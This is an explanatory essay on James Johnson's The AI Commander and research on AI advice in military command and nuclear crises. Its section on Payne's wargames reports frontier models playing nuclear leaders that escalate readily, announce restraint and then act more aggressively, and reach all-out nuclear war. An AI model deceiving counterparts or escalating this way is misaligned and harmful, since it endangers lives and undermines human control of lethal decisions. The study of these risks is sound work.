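# James Johnson's The AI Commander and counterfactual AI in nuclear crises

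## What does The AI Commander argue, and how was it received?

*The AI Commander*, by James Johnson, is about what happens to human command in war when artificial intelligence advises military leaders or acts in their place. Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, considers whether AI can replace human commanders and whether it should. Oxford University Press published the book in January 2024, following his *AI and the Bomb* (2023), which dealt with AI and nuclear strategy.

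The book has an introduction, five chapters and a conclusion titled "No magic bullets". Chapter 1 shares its title with Johnson's article *The AI Commander Problem* (2023), published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. Chapter 2 is about anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to machines, which is also the subject of Johnson's *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2023). Chapter 3, "Tactical generals and strategic corporals", shares its theme with the last part of Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). Chapter 4 is about nuclear brinkmanship, and chapter 5 is about counterfactual scenarios. This account of Johnson's reasons is based on his open-access articles and commentary.

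### Centaurs and strategic actors

Johnson briefly defines command and control as the authority and direction that a commander holds. The term usually also covers the headquarters, networks and procedures through which the commander directs forces. An AI decision aid is software that gathers information, makes predictions or recommends actions, while a person still formally makes the decision. For example, NATO and a team at Johns Hopkins University set out to build a "digital triage assistant" that would advise medics on which casualties to treat first.

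Centaur teaming goes further by having people and AI systems work as one unit, each doing part of the thinking, as when a fighter pilot flies with a group of semi-autonomous drones. Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, popularised the image of the human as the centaur's head and the machine as its body. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, contrast the centaur with the minotaur, a team in which the machine directs the humans.

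Johnson argues that AI systems will become strategic actors in war, whether governments choose this or drift into it, rather than remain neutral tools that multiply human thinking. He also argues that AI cannot replace human judgement in command. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, he puts this second claim very strongly, saying that machines cannot reliably augment the human role in command decisions, let alone take it over. The two claims are compatible because an army can give software the authority to make decisions even if it makes them badly.

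Johnson doubts that a seemingly safe division of labour, in which the machine predicts and the human judges, will hold. A commander looking at a ranked list of threats does not see what the software left out. Johnson draws on the AI researcher Stuart Russell's point that a system which selects information already has power over the person who uses it to decide. States that fear falling behind a rival press for speed, and people under stress and short of time then defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

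Anthropomorphism adds to the misplaced trust. Johnson draws on a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who found three things that make people treat a non-human agent as human: they know far more about humans than about the agent, they badly need to explain or predict what it will do, and they lack company. A soldier in a small unit, whose life depends on an opaque machine, could easily meet all three conditions. Designers also encourage anthropomorphism, because users cooperate more readily with a machine that seems sociable. Most of the evidence comes from civilian robotics, and Johnson calls much of his discussion conceptual and speculative. The discussion gives a reason to expect that soldiers will trust machines too much in the field, but it doesn't measure how large the effect would be.

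Johnson's European Leadership Network commentary illustrates the end point of this drift with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027. Chinese drones, low on battery power and out of contact with their controllers, receive a warning about an American carrier group and must decide whether to engage. Beijing made its choice earlier, by fielding drones that could keep fighting without a link to their commanders, and nobody there chooses to fight the United States when the warning arrives.

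"Strategic actor" can have a stronger or a weaker sense here. The drones in the story use force on their own initiative. A decision aid that ranks options for a general does not, though it may in practice determine what the general does. Johnson's psychological evidence mostly supports the weaker sense, in which software shapes strategically important decisions. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2025), he describes decision-support systems as active participants in a "decision ecology", which fits the weaker sense better. The safeguards he proposes there, including mandatory override mechanisms and ways to calibrate users' trust in the system, presuppose a human who is still formally in charge.

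### The argument from the OODA loop

Johnson bases his case on what it takes to understand a war. His main source is John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and theorist who described decision-making in combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson does not rely on the objection that autonomous weapons are cold, which he calls oversimplified in his European Leadership Network commentary. He points out there that drone pilots, whom many people expected to treat killing as a video game, often form emotional bonds with their targets and suffer for it afterwards.

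Johnson thinks Boyd's main idea in this "OODA loop" concerns the second step, orienting, which means making sense of what one has observed. He thinks the popular version misses this idea. It treats the loop as a lesson about speed, in which whoever completes the cycle faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed. Boyd held that people orient by drawing on everything they bring to the task, including inherited dispositions, culture, past experience and the circumstances as they unfold. Orientation then governs what a commander looks for, which options come to mind, and how the commander interprets reports of an action's results. Those results in turn alter the commander's orientation for the next cycle.

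Critics have called Boyd's OODA loop simplistic, unoriginal and impossible to test. Johnson answers that Boyd never meant it as a tested model, and he uses it as an analogy for how commanders think. The analogy is a fair way to organise his argument, but it cannot prove that the argument is right.

Machine learning, on this account, helps mainly with observing. It finds regularities in a large body of past cases and uses them to fill in what is missing from a new one. (Johnson glosses this "inductive" reasoning as inference from general rules, which is a slip; the argument needs the ordinary sense of generalising from cases.) The method works well for satellite navigation, logistics or sorting open-source intelligence, where the next case resembles the last. Command in war departs from those conditions in several ways:

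- Data are thinnest where the stakes are highest. A system that predicted an adversary's behaviour in a nuclear crisis would have to learn from synthetic simulations, because history offers so few real cases.
- The enemy reacts. An opponent can poison the data, or do something that the training set does not contain.
- Aims change during the fighting, and an algorithm may go on optimising a goal that political leaders have dropped.
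- Small differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes, so that even a close historical match is a poor guide.

Johnson argues that a commander in such conditions needs abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to whatever would best explain it, and enough insight into their own thinking to notice when their usual methods have stopped working. He attributes both abilities to humans but not to machines. He also argues that more data would be little help with some questions, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives, or when a state should sue for peace instead of escalating. These questions are about what to want, so no prediction can answer them, however accurate it is.

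Johnson thinks that confining AI to small tactical jobs would do very little to contain the risk, since tactical decisions have strategic effects and faster machines leave less time to catch a mistake. He draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents. Perrow argued that systems are dangerous when their parts interact in complex ways and also follow on one another without slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone understands it. Johnson's example of a small failure comes from 2003, when the automated system of a Patriot missile battery mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the operators did not correct it, and an American F-18 pilot died. In a crisis between major powers, a similar error could start an escalation that neither side intended.

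Johnson argues that the burden falls first on junior leaders. General Charles Krulak coined the phrase "strategic corporal" in the 1990s for the small-unit leader whose decisions can have strategic consequences. Johnson's strategic corporal must also judge in real time whether a machine's prediction is reliable, whether acting on it would be ethical, and whether the system needs recalibrating because the situation has changed. If the enemy jams communications, the corporal cannot consult anyone else. Some leaders will ignore the software or modify it without permission, and may end up working against the strategy they are supposed to serve.

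The sensors and networks that help a squad also give a distant general a live view of it, which may tempt the general to direct the squad personally. Johnson calls such officers "tactical generals". They undercut mission command, the practice in which senior commanders state the aim and leave subordinates to work out how to reach it. Junior officers then get less practice in making hard decisions, which matters most when the communications link fails. Fewer observations from the field reach the people who make strategy. Units used to detailed orders may also carry out a bad one without objecting. Automation therefore increases the need for judgement at both ends of the chain of command, but reduces the practice through which officers acquire it.

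This last point seems to be the article's strongest, because it does not depend on any fixed limit to what machines can do. The weakest is the opening claim that AI cannot effectively or reliably complement human commanders at all. Johnson goes on to say that AI can reduce the burden of processing data and flag unexpected patterns, and that senior commanders would benefit from richer two-way information as battlefield cloud computing matures. His reasons support a narrower claim, that AI helps with observing but cannot be relied on for orienting.

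### How the argument stands in late 2026

Johnson limited the 2022 article to "narrow" AI, meaning task-specific systems such as image recognition and digital assistants like Siri. The strongest models of late 2026 are not narrow in that sense. They work as agents on long tasks, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. It is hard to see how a system that could only match new cases to old ones could do this. The unqualified claim that machines cannot reason through a novel problem has not held up. The same evidence counts against Barry and Wilcox's version of it in the Modern War Institute article, which holds that generative AI is incapable of abduction.

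Other parts of the argument have held up better. Nobody can check a reading of an adversary's intentions the way a mathematician or a program can check a proof line by line, or the way tests can check software. By the time events show whether the reading was right, it may be too late to act. Real data on nuclear crises also remain scarce, and adversaries still try to deceive each other.

But humans face these difficulties too. No serving general has fought a nuclear war. Johnson admits that human intuition produces biases and blind spots, and claims only that people have a "sporting chance" of judging clearly in the chaos of war. He offers no trial comparing commanders alone, commanders with AI and AI alone, so the claim that humans would orient themselves better in an unprecedented crisis is only a reasonable presumption.

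Questions of value, such as when a state should sue for peace, need separate treatment. A current model can write a well-argued answer, but whether anyone should act on it because the model wrote it depends on who has the right to decide and who is accountable for the result, and greater capability does not settle either question.

Progress in AI has meanwhile made Johnson's other claim, that AI will become a strategic actor, more plausible. When an AI adviser is nearly always right, officers have much less reason to overrule it, and they will probably lose the habit of checking its advice. Johnson wrote that an artificial general intelligence could complete the whole OODA loop without people, making both strategic corporals and tactical generals obsolete. His claim that AI cannot replace commanders therefore holds only for a particular level of technology.

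### Endorsements, reviews and use

The jacket of Johnson's book carries four endorsements, which are publisher's recommendations and not reviews. Andrew Futter, a professor of international politics at Leicester, where Johnson is an honorary fellow, calls the book balanced and sophisticated. R. S. Panwar, a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army, highlights its scenarios and its attention to psychology. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, praises the idea of using AI to develop counterfactual thought experiments for leaders. Scharre restates the book's thesis that AI agents will become strategic actors but are no replacement for human judgement in command. The University of Aberdeen printed shorter versions of all four under the heading "Reviews" in *Dr James Johnson announces new book "The AI Commander"*.

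No journal appears to have published a full scholarly review of *The AI Commander* by December 2026. The Arms Control Association did publish one of Johnson's earlier book, *AI and the Bomb*. The reviewer credits him with a careful account of how AI aggravates the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures alarm another. That judgement concerns nuclear deterrence theory and does not cover *The AI Commander*.

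Barry and Wilcox's Modern War Institute article is the clearest example of someone applying *The AI Commander*. They propose a "neocentaur", which extends Scharre's centaur from physical combat to the thinking done in headquarters at every level of war. They want to pair humans with hybrid AI, which combines a generative model with a system of explicit symbolic rules, because they do not trust purely generative tools when lives are at stake. For the strategic level, they cite Johnson on abduction and self-reflection, and quote him saying that designers cannot remove every unforeseen bias or prepare an AI for situations that are new to it. They conclude from this that strategists need to work closely with hybrid AI.

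Johnson is less supportive of centaurs, or human-machine teams, than this suggests. The same statement appears in the 2022 article, in a passage about biased medical software, and a few pages later he warns that even a well-aligned team may leave commanders less prepared for the unexpected. Barry and Wilcox are closer to his view when they write about "minotaur drift", their term for people under pressure giving up oversight to a machine to gain speed.

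### Anthony King's rival account

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, names Johnson in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) among the scholars who expect AI to take over command, and argues that such predictions rest on thin and selective evidence. Johnson doubts machine judgement, but the criticism still applies to him because he expects commanders to surrender authority through automation bias.

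King relies mainly on interviews with insiders in the American, British and Israeli armed forces and technology companies. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) puts the number at 123, while the political scientist Sarah Kreps puts it at 126 in an endorsement. King concludes that armed forces use AI to process data faster and at a larger scale than humans can, which helps them to plan, choose targets and conduct cyber operations. He finds that commanders still make the decisions, and that the large change is in how armed forces are organised. Military software and data need constant revision, so civilian technologists now work beside officers in operational headquarters. King sees this partnership as a "military-tech complex" that may become as powerful as the military-industrial complex of the last century. Freedman (2026), in a *Foreign Affairs* review of *AI, Automation,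 and War*, also stresses that King emphasises social and political forces over technological determinism.

King also disputes the idea of the centaur. Jacobin reports that he rejects the term "human-machine teaming" when it puts the system on an equal footing with the people. In his view, the software looks like a colleague only because this picture leaves out the programmers, data scientists and analysts who keep it working. A reader who accepts this will worry less about an AI commander than about the influence private companies gain over the conduct of war.

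King has the better evidence about the past decade, and he deliberately avoids forecasting far beyond it. Johnson's claim is about where present habits lead, so King's interviews cannot refute it. It is also unclear how much interviews could reveal about automation bias, since officers who defer to a machine may sincerely believe they are exercising judgement. Lavender, an Israeli system that supplied targets during the war in Gaza, shows why such deference can be hard to detect. Barry and Wilcox argue in the Modern War Institute article that the Israeli military intended Lavender to operate under deliberate human oversight, but that it became a way to off-load human decisions. If they are right, an observer who asked only whether humans still formally made the decisions would have missed the change Johnson describes.

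## How could AI advice push a nuclear crisis towards war?

Deferring to a machine could do the most harm in a nuclear crisis, because nobody can take back a mistaken launch. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), Johnson argues that AI could draw nuclear-armed states into a war that none of them chose. On his account, leaders trust an AI decision aid too much, the pace of events leaves them less time to think, and they miss a rival's signals of restraint.

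AI advice could push a crisis towards war through inadvertent or accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately without meaning to escalate, but the other side sees the act as escalation. This could happen if a decision aid labelled a rival's routine exercise as preparation for an attack and a leader responded by putting missiles on alert. Accidental escalation comes from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. For example, the software might report a missile that does not exist, and the leader might fire back.

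### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

Johnson builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained how states can use the risk of such a war to bargain. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling argues that when two states can destroy each other, neither can easily convince the other that it would answer a limited attack with all-out war, since doing so would be suicidal. But it can threaten to create a risk of all-out war, which Schelling calls a "threat that leaves something to chance". The outcome has to depend on something outside the threatening state's control, such as a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misreading of the enemy.

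Schelling compares brinkmanship to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe the threat. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because the boat might tip over. Brinkmanship likewise presses an opponent with a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. A government raises this risk by doing something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping the conflict limited. It cannot do so by announcing that it is now 7% ready for war instead of 2%.

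The purest form of the threat is what Schelling calls a "little black box", which contains a roulette wheel and a device that would unquestionably provoke total war. The wheel spins once a day, with a known chance of setting off the device, and the owner cannot stop it until the enemy meets the owner's demands. The daily chance must be small, because war could come before the enemy has had time to comply. If the chance at each spin is p, the chance of war within n spins is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Schelling also considers a risk of 1% a week, which comes to about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year, so the owner is relying on the enemy to give in quickly. In a footnote, Schelling suggests that a more automatic box may be less risky, because an enemy who knows that nobody can stop it has less reason to hold out.

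Schelling's "little black box" could start a war even when the enemy had done nothing new. Johnson applies the phrase to a different machine, which launches nuclear weapons automatically in response to an attack. If that machine worked perfectly, it would launch only if someone attacked. Its element of chance comes from malfunction and deception, so Schelling's footnote gives Johnson less support than his use of the passage suggests.

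### The case for and against automatic launch

The nearest real example is the Soviet system Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that, once someone had switched it on, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no active communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official made the final decision, so the system was only partly automatic.

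Johnson sets out the case that automation would make deterrence more stable. A rival that knows exactly what would trigger the machine has less reason to test its opponent's resolve. The machine would also remove doubt about whether a human leader would order a retaliatory strike that could no longer save anyone. Johnson adds that when the danger comes from a mechanism, the crisis is less a test of each leader's will, and a leader may lose less face by backing down.

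Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to test whether automation makes a threat more believable. British members of parliament and two samples of the British public read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help Estonia, and the researchers randomly varied the warning. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. All three samples gave some evidence, though inconsistent, that automated threats had a further advantage over explicit threats under human control.

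Even if automated threats had been clearly more credible, that would not have shown that automation makes a crisis more stable. The threat in the experiment protected an invasion, so the extra credibility would have helped an aggressor. Automated threats also made the public more willing to raise military spending than vague threats did, which could leave the threatening state facing a better-armed opponent later. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of parliament did not.

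Johnson argues against automatic launch because it could weaken control over nuclear weapons. A nuclear force needs positive control, which ensures that weapons launch when the proper authority orders it, and negative control, which prevents them from launching otherwise. Attackers could undermine positive control with a cyberattack or poisoned data. They could undermine negative control by feeding the system false signals or staging an attack that seems to come from someone else. Nobody could correct the error once the machine was running. Johnson also objects that just war theory requires a proper authority to decide on war, and that a machine is not one. He concludes that the risks outweigh any likely gain in bargaining.

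Johnson's discussion of revenge gives another reason to doubt the case for automation. He draws on work by the political scientist Rose McDermott and colleagues, who argue that the desire for revenge explains why leaders would retaliate even when they had nothing to gain. If rivals expect this, they already have good reason to believe a leader's threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A machine would then add little deterrence while creating a risk of launch by mistake.

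Johnson says nuclear powers currently agree that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit of automating retaliation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments still allow AI to advise the people who decide.

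### From trust in the machine to a missed signal

The path from AI advice to war begins with anthropomorphism. In *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (2024), Johnson argues that the ordinary words used to describe AI encourage it. When researchers say that a system "understands" or "learns", operators may conclude that it grasps a situation as a person would. Calling a system "ethical" can lead soldiers to treat it as a moral authority. Johnson also cites studies in which people judged human-like digital assistants to be more intelligent and credible than plain ones.

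Misplaced confidence then makes people careless. Johnson cites a finding that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Nobody thinks that brakes have a mind, so people can evidently become complacent about a machine without anthropomorphising it. The rest of Johnson's causal chain could therefore hold even if its first link, anthropomorphism, turned out to be weak.

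The next link is deference to machines, which results in automation bias. Johnson gives three reasons for it: people presume that the output rests on hard science, they see that algorithms work at a speed and complexity beyond human capacity, and they fear that the machine will overrule or outsmart them.

Deference to AI matters more when there is little time to notice a mistake. Johnson accepts that AI seems able to give commanders longer to deliberate, but he expects it also to speed up warfare, leaving them with less time overall. This seems most likely when both sides have such systems and act quickly on their output. A government that used faster analysis only to get earlier warning could still gain time. Johnson also doubts that new technology would make a hurried leader consult a wider range of people, and this is harder to dispute.

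Finally, AI could disrupt signalling. In a crisis, a leader has to appear willing to fight over the issue but also to hold fire for now, and the rival needs time and some empathy to read both messages. Johnson draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that people who expect hostility take ambiguous information as confirming it. Leaders also overestimate their own control of events and tend to see their adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are, so they can easily mistake a local commander's blunder for policy. Johnson argues that if machines determine how fast a crisis moves, even clear evidence of a rival's peaceful intentions may arrive too late to use.

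In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), Johnson extends the argument to generative AI, which can simulate an adversary's intentions and how a crisis might escalate. He calls this "synthetic foresight" and contrasts it with practices such as wargaming, which discipline planners' imaginations by making them work through uncertainty systematically.

Johnson concedes in the brinkmanship article that his arguments, like Schelling's, are "mostly deductive", because so little evidence exists about nuclear escalation. Three studies from 2026 test parts of his argument.

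### Deference among West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) measured both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Aversion can also cause deaths, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner and shot the plane down.

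In May 2025, the researchers ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. To match the cadets, they used only people from the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

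In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both figures include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance.

Reported algorithm aversion was far more common, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but these figures probably overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues count anyone who receives correct advice and does not switch answers as averse, and the number of trials suggests that they included people whose first answer was already right. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis. Counting only the trials where the cadet and the AI disagreed should have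 given a much smaller number. The researchers accept that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

The automation bias result still bears directly on Johnson's second link. People deferred to the adviser to a limited extent, and future officers did so less. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, which fits Johnson's idea that people defer to what seems scientifically sound. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human, so there is no sign that cadets grant a machine extra authority for being a machine. Johnson recommends training against automation bias, and the cadets' weaker deference is encouraging on that point, though the study cannot show that their training caused it.

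This task differs greatly from a nuclear crisis. In the easier rounds, people could check the aircraft against a guide, but nobody can check a rival's intentions that way. The cadets were also students in their early twenties, not heads of government. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate, so a very good decision aid might attract more deference than this adviser did. The experiment did not test anthropomorphism or include a rival whose signals could be misread.

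### Frontier models as national leaders

Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied AI models rather than the people who use them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) lists Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* among works that had to theorise about how AI would reason in a crisis without data on its actual decisions. To collect such data, Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

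On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that would push the action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

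The models escalated readily. In 95% of games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use. Some of the higher steps are threats, so this figure doesn't measure how often weapons were fired. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The rules probably explain part of the models' refusal to concede. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a player had little to gain from compromise. A real government might value peace more than a disputed province. Payne suggests that the models' training, or a belief that any concession would ruin their reputation, might explain the refusal. The games cannot separate these explanations from the effect of the scoring.

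The results on accidents are more useful for Johnson's argument. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents raised a lesser action to the maximum. In one case, GPT-5.2 had described its intended strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Johnson fears this kind of accidental escalation, although these accidents came from the simulation's rules, not from a fault in the model.

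Signalling also failed, because some signals were deceptive and others came from a player that later changed its behaviour. Johnson instead attributes such failures to a lack of time. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but its actions went beyond its announcements 70% of the time at middle levels of escalation and 60% of the time at high levels. GPT-5.2 built up a reputation for restraint, and its opponents still expected restraint when it was about to strike.

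GPT-5.2 changed most in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000, and it won six of eight games, compared with none of its four open-ended games. These results don't directly support Johnson's claim about time, because the deadline limited the number of turns left in the game rather than the time available to think about each one. They show how the model behaved when defeat was close. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate.

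The games show that a model can look restrained in one setting and act very aggressively in another, which would make it difficult for a government to predict how its AI adviser would behave. No human took part, so the games don't show whether a leader would trust such a model or overrule it.

### The advice itself

Jensen and his colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing advice. In their benchmark, a model must recommend a course of action for a particular state. The benchmark contains 151 scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation. The researchers put every version of every question to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

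Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. GPT-5.2 was also tested in Payne's study, where it reached the tactical nuclear level in every game with a deadline. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the behaviour in Payne's games as a fixed trait of the models.

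The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time, but neither should change an adviser's view on whether to make a nuclear threat.

On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option significantly increased the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

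These results bear on one premise of Johnson's argument, that AI advice may be bad enough to make deferring to it dangerous. The instability supports that premise. The overall rates are harder to interpret because the researchers did not ask human experts the same questions, and the experts might have recommended nuclear threats just as often. The benchmark also did not include a leader who could reject the advice or a rival who could respond to it.

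### Foxes and hedgehogs

In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (*Defence Studies*, August 2026), Johnson argues that leaders with different styles of thinking would trust, question or override the same machine-generated advice in different ways, and that a leader's style matters as much as how the AI works. This corrects his earlier chain, which treats leaders as if they would all respond to a machine in much the same way. He uses two styles described by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied how well experts forecast political events. Foxes are flexible, think in probabilities and draw on many ideas, while hedgehogs hold to one doctrine and fit events into it.

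The unstable answers in the benchmark could affect hedgehogs and foxes differently. A hedgehog who already believed that the enemy was about to attack might accept a recommendation to threaten nuclear force because it fitted that belief, and reject a milder one as naive. The same leader could therefore show automation bias one day and algorithm aversion the next. A fox would be more likely to ask again, discover that the answer had changed, and give it less weight. But a fox who kept questioning the system might hesitate when a quick reply was needed.

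Johnson also considers what these differences mean for deterrence and for signalling between rivals. A government that wants to show restraint has to guess how the other side's software will interpret its message, and then how the leader will treat the output. The cadet experiment would be a natural starting point for testing this. It recorded participants' knowledge of AI and their trust in it, neither of which predicted who would follow wrong advice, but not whether they thought like foxes or hedgehogs.

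## How do Johnson's counterfactual scenarios work?

No two nuclear powers with AI advisers have yet come to the brink of war, so Johnson also reasons from invented crises. Chapter 5 of *The AI Commander* is titled "Thinking forward with counterfactuals", as is a section of his earlier open-access article *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (2022). The account below is based on the article.

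A counterfactual is a reasoned account of what would follow if some fact were different. The changed fact is the antecedent, and the outcome that supposedly follows is the consequent. Johnson takes this method, which historians use to explore how the past might have gone, and applies it to how a nuclear war might start.

### The "official future"

Johnson wants to challenge the "official future", a phrase he takes from Henry Kissinger for the assumptions about the future that officials share and rarely examine. He thinks nuclear policy officials assume that leaders are rational, that fear of destruction will restrain them, and that they can keep a crisis under control. He also thinks luck has played a larger part in preventing nuclear war than planners admit.

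Hindsight makes these assumptions harder to question. If asked whether Europe could avoid a great war, people in 1913 would have answered very differently from people today, because the war now looks inevitable. Experts also overrate new technology. After the British used poison gas in the First World War, many predicted that it would transform warfare, but it proved less practical than ordinary explosives.

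In Johnson's view, a scenario succeeds, whether or not it comes true, if it changes how policymakers see a risk and, eventually, how they act. This is a reasonable aim, but a misleading story can change minds too, so the rules for building scenarios matter a lot.

### Weber's future counterfactual

The political scientist Steven Weber argued that the rules for alternative pasts also work for imagined futures. A scenario in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives his 1914 visit to Sarajevo follows the real record up to that moment, which Weber calls time T. Everything after T is an imagined future, even though it lies in our past. An author who sets T in 2030 likewise imagines what happens after it. Johnson admits that "future counterfactual" is an oxymoron, but he finds the exercise useful.

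One objection to counterfactuals about the future is that possible futures are infinite, whereas known events constrain counterfactuals about the past. Johnson replies that writers can use tested theories or criteria to keep a scenario consistent, stay within current science, and choose antecedents that already exist or soon will, such as AI and cyber weapons.

These replies constrain how a scenario starts much better than how it develops. Knowing that AI exists doesn't help us much in predicting what a frightened leader would do with its advice. Johnson also applies the objection to history, suggesting that an open future should make people humbler about how well they understand the past. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two futures.

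### The criteria

Johnson adapts his criteria from Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the edited volume that contains Weber's chapter:

- The author states the antecedent and the consequent, and considers what else would change along with the antecedent. Johnson's example is John Mearsheimer's claim that, all else equal, war is likelier in a world of several great powers than in a world of two. Critics reply that all else could not be equal, since a third power would alter how the other two behave.
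- Each step follows from the one before for a stated reason. The author names the "driving forces" of the plot and decides how far back to trace them. A story about AI might begin with growing computing power and commercial interest, without explaining where the commercial interest came from.
- The story changes as little of the known record as possible, which is the minimal-rewrite rule. Sparing the Archduke is a small change. No record of 2030 exists to rewrite, so Johnson asks authors to separate what is nearly fixed, such as demography or weapons already in development, from what is uncertain.
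- The story fits well-established theory and relevant statistics, and the author says what evidence would count against it.
- Its generalisations are "projectable", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A projectable generalisation, such as that fire needs oxygen, holds in cases nobody has yet observed. A coincidence of one time and place does not.
- The causal chain is short. Johnson follows the political scientist James Fearon, who would allow counterfactuals only where the mechanisms are well understood and the range is small enough that they do not interact.

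Theory and statistics should rule out more bad scenarios than any other test, but in this field they have the least evidence behind them. Johnson lists the Cuban Missile Crisis and the end of the Cold War among the failures of deterrence theory, and he accepts that data on nuclear war are scarce.

### A false flag in the South China Sea

Johnson builds three scenarios on the same assumptions: two nuclear-armed rivals are in a crisis, each reads the other's defensive moves as threats, one has a military advantage, and the technology is in use or in development.

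In the most complex of the three scenarios, a conflict has just begun in the South China Sea. A third party, perhaps a terrorist group or a state's proxy, carries out a false-flag attack, which appears to come from someone else.

| Step | What happens | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite attack | Hackers attack the early-warning satellites that would alert the American and Chinese governments to a nuclear attack. Each government blames the other. | Bots or faked data could help, but ordinary hacking would do. |
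| US alert | Washington fears losing the warning on which its plans for a quick launch depend, and raises its nuclear alert level. | Nothing |
| Malware | To show resolve, the US attacks China's conventional command network and accidentally disables part of its nuclear command system. | Nothing |
| Delegation | Beijing fears that its leaders will lose control of their missiles, and gives "pre-launch authority" to remote AI decision support. | This step needs AI. |
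| Guam | China launches a limited nuclear strike on American bases in Guam, which Washington sees as unprovoked. | Unclear |

AI is essential only to the delegation step, and Johnson does not say what the software does with its authority. He attributes the strike to China's lack of evidence about who attacked it and to intense domestic pressure, which would affect politicians but not software. Without the delegation step, leaders who feared losing control of their missiles would still have the same reason to strike. They could also delegate to officers instead, much as the Soviet Perimeter system passed authority to an official in a bunker.

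The malware contributes more to the plot because it gives Beijing direct evidence of an attack on its nuclear command. Yet Johnson's diagram leaves it out and has China delegate because of the satellite attack. The danger at this point comes from running conventional and nuclear forces through connected systems. None of this refutes Johnson's hypothesis, which concerns "disruptive emerging technology" in general, but the scenario is weak evidence about AI in particular.

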